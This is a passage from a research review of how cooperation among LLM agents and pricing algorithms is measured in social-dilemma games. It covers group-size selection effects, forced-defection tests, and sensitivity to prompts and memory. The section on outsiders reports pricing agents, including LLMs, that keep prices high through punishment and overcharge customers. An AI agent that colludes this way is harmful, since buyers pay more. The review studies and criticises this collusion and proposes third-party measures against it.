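Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that selection had a much worse effect in large groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write strategies and then turn its own strategies into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group ("Collective") and half for one that served the agent itself ("Selfish"). The resulting 9,216 programs could play each other in large groups without further calls to the models.

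The programs played three games, each with 20 rounds, and in each round they saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. The first was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half of the group contributed to preventing a disaster. In the third, players harvested a shared resource that shrank if too many took too much.

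To model selection, the researchers simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two attitudes. After playing at least four games, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer. The user had a 50% chance of copying the peer's choice if both had earned the same, and a higher chance if the peer had earned more. A user who switched received a random program from those written by that model with that attitude. Occasionally, a user's model or attitude changed at random.

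After about 2,000 generations, the results depended strongly on the size of the groups:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest. The 23% in the disaster game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. Such a group scores above 0% because the lowest total occurs when the group falls one contributor short and everyone else's contributions are wasted.

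Selection also favoured some of the strategies that were worst for the group. When GPT's Selfish programs played only among themselves in the public goods game, welfare was close to the lowest possible. Yet in groups of 64, the share of users with these programs grew to 65% of the population. Gemini's Selfish programs kept welfare fairly high when they played among themselves, but only 16% of users ended up with them.

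Willis and colleagues suggest that smaller groups did better because some contained mostly Collective agents and earned much more than others. If half of all agents are Collective, about 31% of random groups of four will be at least three quarters Collective, compared with fewer than one in 20,000 groups of 64. Large groups therefore have similar mixes of agents, and within each group, free-riders earn more than contributors.

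Chance differences between groups would not be enough on their own. Even in groups of four, contributing to the public good raises a player's payoff only if it leads the others to contribute more in later rounds. Many of the Collective programs respond this way, since they keep contributing only while enough others do. But in a group of 64, one player barely changes the number of contributors that everyone sees.

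Both this study and CoopEval fit the idea that selection spreads cooperation where others' responses lower a defector's payoff, and spreads defection where they don't. Several differences between the studies could explain why CoopEval's repeated games ended so much better. CoopEval's agents played in groups of two or three and saw what each partner had done, so they could respond to a defector more easily. All were instructed to pursue their own points, yet many cooperated with partners who also cooperated, so selection could favour self-interested agents that cooperated. In the public goods game of Willis and colleagues, Selfish programs cooperated in only 8 to 14% of the situations tested.

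The selection rules also differed. In CoopEval, a model that earned even slightly more than average always increased its share of the population. In the simulated population, a user who had earned the least possible would copy a peer who had earned the most possible only 73% of the time. Changing the strength of imitation affected Willis and colleagues' results, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes. Running CoopEval's public goods game with more players, or showing its agents only the number of contributors, would help show which difference matters most.

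## What can a high cooperation score fail to show?

A group whose members all cooperate gets the same score whether they would punish a defector or tolerate one. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, two players who always cooperate earn 3 points each per round. So do two players who both use tit-for-tat, grim trigger, or a strategy that answers any defection with two rounds of defection.

A researcher can separate them by forcing one player to defect. In the table below, this happens in round 5 of a ten-round game, and both players then go back to their own strategies. The player forced to defect would otherwise earn 18 points in rounds 5 to 10.

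| Both players use | Forced defector's points, rounds 5–10 | Does cooperation return? |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 19 | At once |
| Tit-for-tat | 15 | No, they take turns defecting |
| Grim trigger | 14 | No |
| Two rounds of punishment | 17 | After two rounds |

Only the constant cooperators let the defector profit. The other pairs deter defection, but only the last one returns to cooperation afterward. A forced-defection test therefore has to measure both the defector's gain or loss and whether cooperation resumes.

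### Forcing a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran this test on pricing algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main setting, two firms sell similar products and each sets a price in every period. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each gains by undercutting the other. This is a social dilemma in which keeping the price high counts as cooperation and cutting it counts as defection.

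A Q-learner set each firm's price, choosing among 15 levels after seeing both prices from the previous period. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The learners' profits averaged 85% on a scale from 0%, the profit in the one-round equilibrium, to 100%, the profit of a monopoly.

A high cooperation score could mean that the learners had not learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learners held back output, which kept prices up, most strongly when they had no memory and maximized only current profit. Such learners can't punish defectors, so their high prices were probably a mistake.

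To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had finished, then made one learner cut its price for a single period to the level that would bring it the most immediate profit. The other learner cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the defector earned less profit overall than if it had not cut its price. From one common starting price, the loss was 3 to 4% on average.

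After a small forced price cut, both learners lowered their prices even further before raising them again. This extra drop makes sense as punishment, but not if prices were just drifting back to their usual level. The researchers never observed grim trigger. They point out that learners that still try random prices would soon set it off and get stuck in permanent punishment.

Two further checks linked the high prices to punishment. Learners without memory earned little more than the one-round equilibrium profit. When the researchers cut the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, making future losses matter much less, the score fell to 16%. The punishments were still imperfect. Each learner's strategy was the best reply to the other's in only about half of the sessions, though strategies in the rest came very close. The strategies were almost never subgame-perfect.

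Other pricing algorithms can reach high prices without learning to punish so reliably. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer type of reinforcement learner in the same kind of market. It could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods instead of about a million, but its punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of cases. In the others, the gain from cutting the price was typically a few hundredths of a percent, perhaps too little for a learner to notice. In *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), only 2 of 50 experiments showed a response that looked like punishment, and in the rest the agents did not change their prices.

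Researchers have also forced defections on language models. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each of two agents chose a quantity, and a larger quantity lowered the other's profit. When the researchers raised one agent's quantity to 5.625, the other chose 5. A quantity of about 4.7 would have maximized its own profit, so it gave up a little profit to retaliate. When the researchers then lowered the first agent's quantity to 2.5, the other returned to 3.75. This is only one sequence, and cooperation returned only after the researchers imposed something like an apology, so it doesn't establish whether the agents would have recovered by themselves.

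*SODE* (2026) proposes two measures that make such results easier to compare. The first is an agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. The second is how far its cooperation falls after a partner exploits it. Agents that always cooperate and agents that always defect both score zero on the first measure, so it is informative only alongside the ordinary cooperation rate.

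### Cooperation that ignores the incentives

A researcher can also change the game rather than how the partners play, for example by varying whether players keep the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, which is consistent with cooperating partly because a partner could respond later. The Qwen model cooperated 100% of the time in both conditions. A test with only fixed partners would have made the model look like an ideal partner, without showing that it cooperated just as often when partners changed.

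Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, carried this approach furthest. In their game, each of six players starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, each player keeps their remaining units. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*, which the players know.

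If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each can expect 40 × (1 − *p*). So the group does best by contributing nothing when the risk *p* is below one half, and by contributing exactly the target when it is above. At zero risk, every unit contributed is wasted, because contributions are never paid back and there is no catastrophe to prevent.

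The researchers had six copies of each of five models play ten games at each of 11 risk levels from 0 to 1. A group that always did what was best for it would average 25.5 units per player.

| Model | Groups reaching the target | Average payoff | Contribution at zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70% | 19.2 | 0.0 |
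| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 10.9 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 5.0 | 37.4 |

Gemini and Grok groups both had perfect success rates, but the Grok agents kept contributing long after the target was safe and earned a quarter as much. Qwen agents kept contributing 2 units until the last round, when almost all of them contributed nothing. Their groups nearly always failed, although every one would have succeeded if its members had repeated their previous move.

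All the models except Grok contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Strong risk aversion could explain why an agent pays its share at 10% risk, but not why four of the five models paid at zero risk.

Knowing which choice earned more did not seem to be enough to change how much the models contributed. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked whether an agent would earn more on average by contributing its share and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions in the game hardly changed.

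Each model also played in a group with five scripted partners. The models made the best possible play in only 186 of these 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best play happened to be the equal share. When their partners never contributed, the Qwen and Grok agents each contributed more than 11 units after the target had become unreachable. Some of this may be due to arithmetic errors, because the prompt didn't show the running total.

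Tests with groups of a single model also did not show how fragile the equal split was. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and no agent had contributed extra. Groups of Claude agents contributed slightly more than needed, which lowered their payoff in the single-model test but meant they could cover the same shortfall in the mixed test.

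Selection for higher payoffs gave different results depending on how agents were grouped. When the whole population was six agents, they all played in the same group, where whoever contributed least earned most. At a risk of 90%, selection in this population reduced success to 47%, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. In a population of 30, with groups of six drawn at random, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

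### Similar totals, different people

Some researchers judge language-model agents by whether they cooperate about as much as people do, but matching an average is a weak test. If 40% of a population always cooperates and the rest never do, the cooperation rate is the same as if everyone cooperated 40% of the time, but a new sanction could affect the two populations very differently.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people from an earlier experiment who had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Two cooperators earned 7 each, and a player who defected on a cooperator earned 10. The dilemma was mild because a player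 facing a defector earned nothing whether they cooperated or defected.

The researchers tried nine models on the lattice and kept the one whose average was closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4. Cooperation among its agents fell early and then levelled off, as it had among people, and it was similar in both networks. But the averages matched only roughly, even for a model chosen because it matched best:

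| | Cooperation rate, people | Cooperation rate, model | Spread between people | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |

The spread is the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates, in percentage points. On the lattice, people differed from each other more than twice as much as the agents did. In the uneven network, the spreads were similar, perhaps because the agents had different numbers of neighbours.

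The agents also followed different rules from people. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given its last move and how many of its neighbours had just cooperated. For lattice players who had just cooperated, the agents' probabilities differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. Among those who had just defected, the agents responded to cooperative neighbours in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random brought some of the totals closer to the human data, but the rules still didn't match.

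Even if the agents cooperate well, an experimenter can't use them to predict how people would react to a fine or a change of partners, because those reactions depend on the rules that individuals follow, not on the average level of cooperation.

### How much the agents can see

Small changes to an experiment can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from 0 to 80. Seven models played four games with copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The prompts told agents to aim for long-term reward and gave the chance of another round as 99%. A few of the results show how much the setting matters:

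| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues classify 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as ones where cooperation declines with longer histories, and the other 10 as ones where it stays at 95% or above. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-120B looks fairly cooperative when it sees two past rounds but looks like a free-rider when it sees 80. CoopEval tested only one history length in its repeated games, where agents saw the last three rounds.

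In the trust game, cooperation largely recovered when the researchers kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation, so longer prompts were not the main cause of the decline. Agents seem to keep reacting to old defections for as long as they can see them, so a short memory has much the same effect as forgiveness.

Asking agents to reason in writing often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B agents with 80 visible rounds cooperated 100% of the time when they gave only a decision and 6.9% when they reasoned first.

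The researchers also trained Mistral-7B further on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and also rose in the other three. They selected the examples for their reasoning, not their final choice, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to reason ahead, or just to cooperate. Games between copies of the new model can't show which it learned, but forcing a player to defect could.

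### Wording, familiar games and goals

Huynh and colleagues' original prompt twice hinted at an equal split. When they removed the hints, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and its groups began to reach the target, though they earned less because they contributed more than necessary. One rewording that kept every rule the same lowered Grok's contribution from 35.1 to 20.6. The other three models' contributions hardly changed in either case. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that a few seemingly innocuous phrases in pricing agents' instructions substantially changed the prices the agents set.

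An agent may also recognise the prisoner's dilemma from its training text and repeat a standard answer without working out the payoffs. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues called the two moves "green" and "brown" to make this less likely, but an agent may still recognise the game from its payoffs. A stronger check is to keep the game recognisable but change the payoffs so that the standard answer is wrong, as in the zero-risk version of the catastrophe game.

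The stated goal matters even more when researchers compare experiments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal, while CoopEval told its agents to maximise their own points. An agent that contributes in the first experiment may have assumed its user wants it to help the group, while one that defects in the second may only be following instructions.

Huynh and colleagues separated the effect of a goal from the effect of moral language. One version of their prompt replaced words such as "disaster" and "must" with neutral ones. Another used the same neutral wording but added that the player's own cash payoff was the only thing that mattered. At zero risk, the average contributions were:

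| Model | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and selfish goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

For three models, much of the apparently pointless generosity disappeared once the prompt stated a goal. But at a risk of 10%, Claude and Gemini agents with the selfish goal still gave about 20 units, although keeping everything has a much higher expected payoff. Only GPT went from giving little at low risk (7.7 units) to giving its share at high risk (20.1). The experiment used one phrasing of the goal and didn't compare it with an instruction to help the group, so the effect might come from having any clear goal or from this specific one.

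Neither kind of prompt is the correct one. A prompt without a goal shows what a model does when its user hasn't thought about which goal to give it, while a prompt with a selfish goal shows whether the model can find cooperation worthwhile for its own earnings. Results from one kind are weak evidence about the other.

### What the measurements leave out

Counting punishments is misleading if the action has another use. In the Harvest game, agents fired beams to keep rivals away from the apples, and the group's harvest improved as a side effect. To test for punishment, a researcher could compare how often agents fire at greedy and at careful harvesters when equally many apples are nearby. The researcher could then repeat the test in a version where removing a rival leaves the shooter no extra apples. An agent that stops firing in that version was probably firing to get more apples.

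A total can also hide who benefits. When Calvano and colleagues gave one firm half the costs of the other, the pair still achieved 76% of the possible profit gain, but the less efficient firm benefited more. Its profit, as a multiple of what it would have earned in the one-round equilibrium, was 27% higher than its rival's. Reporting the lowest individual payoff next to the total would reveal some of these differences with almost no extra work.

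An average over a few runs can also hide large differences between them. In the traveller's dilemma with 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B's average cooperation rate over three runs was 34%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. This implies that one run was highly cooperative and the other two had very little cooperation, so none was close to the average. Early moves can determine how cooperative a run becomes, because a defection stays visible for many rounds and encourages more.

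If one run in five collapses into defection, an experiment with three runs has a 51% chance of missing the problem, and an experiment with ten runs has an 11% chance. Even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. An experiment with few runs should therefore report each one separately.

### When cooperation harms outsiders

Calvano and colleagues' learners overcharged their customers by cooperating with each other, deterring defectors with short punishments, and then going back to cooperating. Many of the experiments in other games were trying to achieve this same pattern of behavior.

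An example shows how much depends on whose payoffs count. Suppose two firms make a product at no cost, and the price is 15 minus the total quantity they sell. Buyers' surplus is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay.

| | Firms cooperate (3.75 each) | Firms compete (5 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 7.50 | 5.00 |
| Firms' total profit | 56.25 | 50.00 |
| Buyers' surplus | 28.13 | 50.00 |
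| Everyone | 84.38 | 100.00 |

Cooperation between the firms raises welfare by 6.25 if welfare means the total payoff of the players and only the firms are players, but the same strategies lower welfare by almost 16 if it also includes the buyers.

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, define collusion as undesired cooperative behaviour. They list the conditions that help it last, including a small group that meets repeatedly, members who can observe each other, and a credible way to punish cheating. The same conditions help a group maintain a fishery or a public good.

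Outsiders who want to break up a cartel therefore use this field's methods in reverse. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the others before they can notice and respond. A leniency programme deliberately puts members in a prisoner's dilemma by giving immunity to the first one that confesses. Regulators also fine members for cooperating with the cartel, and to deter them, the fine has to exceed what they gain. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that damages grow with the size and duration of the overcharge, while fixed fines don't.

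The problem also occurs outside simulations. Frick describes a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2023), in which margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level, and the text they produced suggests that concern about price wars contributed.

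Researchers who build these tests can reply that they are measuring an ability, and that whether its use is desirable is a separate question. An agent that can't deter a defector or restart cooperation will be a poor partner even when cooperation is desirable, so it is useful to know about this weakness in advance. A forced-defection test of this ability works equally well on fishermen and on cartels. Idowu and colleagues' definition supports the reply, because it counts cooperation as collusive when somebody doesn't want it, regardless of how the agents achieve it.

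The reply works for a forced-defection test, but less well for a welfare score, because whoever calculates the score has already decided whose payoffs to add up. It also holds only if people do nothing with the results except read them. If developers train agents to raise the score, or users keep the agents that score best, they also select for a tendency to cooperate. That tendency may carry over to markets where buyers need the agents to compete. Groups of learners have also enforced norms that benefit nobody, so a group's ability to enforce a norm doesn't show that the norm is worth having.

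Testers could address much of this by adding games in which the players' cooperation harms a third party and reporting that party's payoff separately. An agent that maintains a shared fishery but won't help fix prices would then score differently from one that cooperates in both. The testers would still have to decide and state which of the two agents they want.
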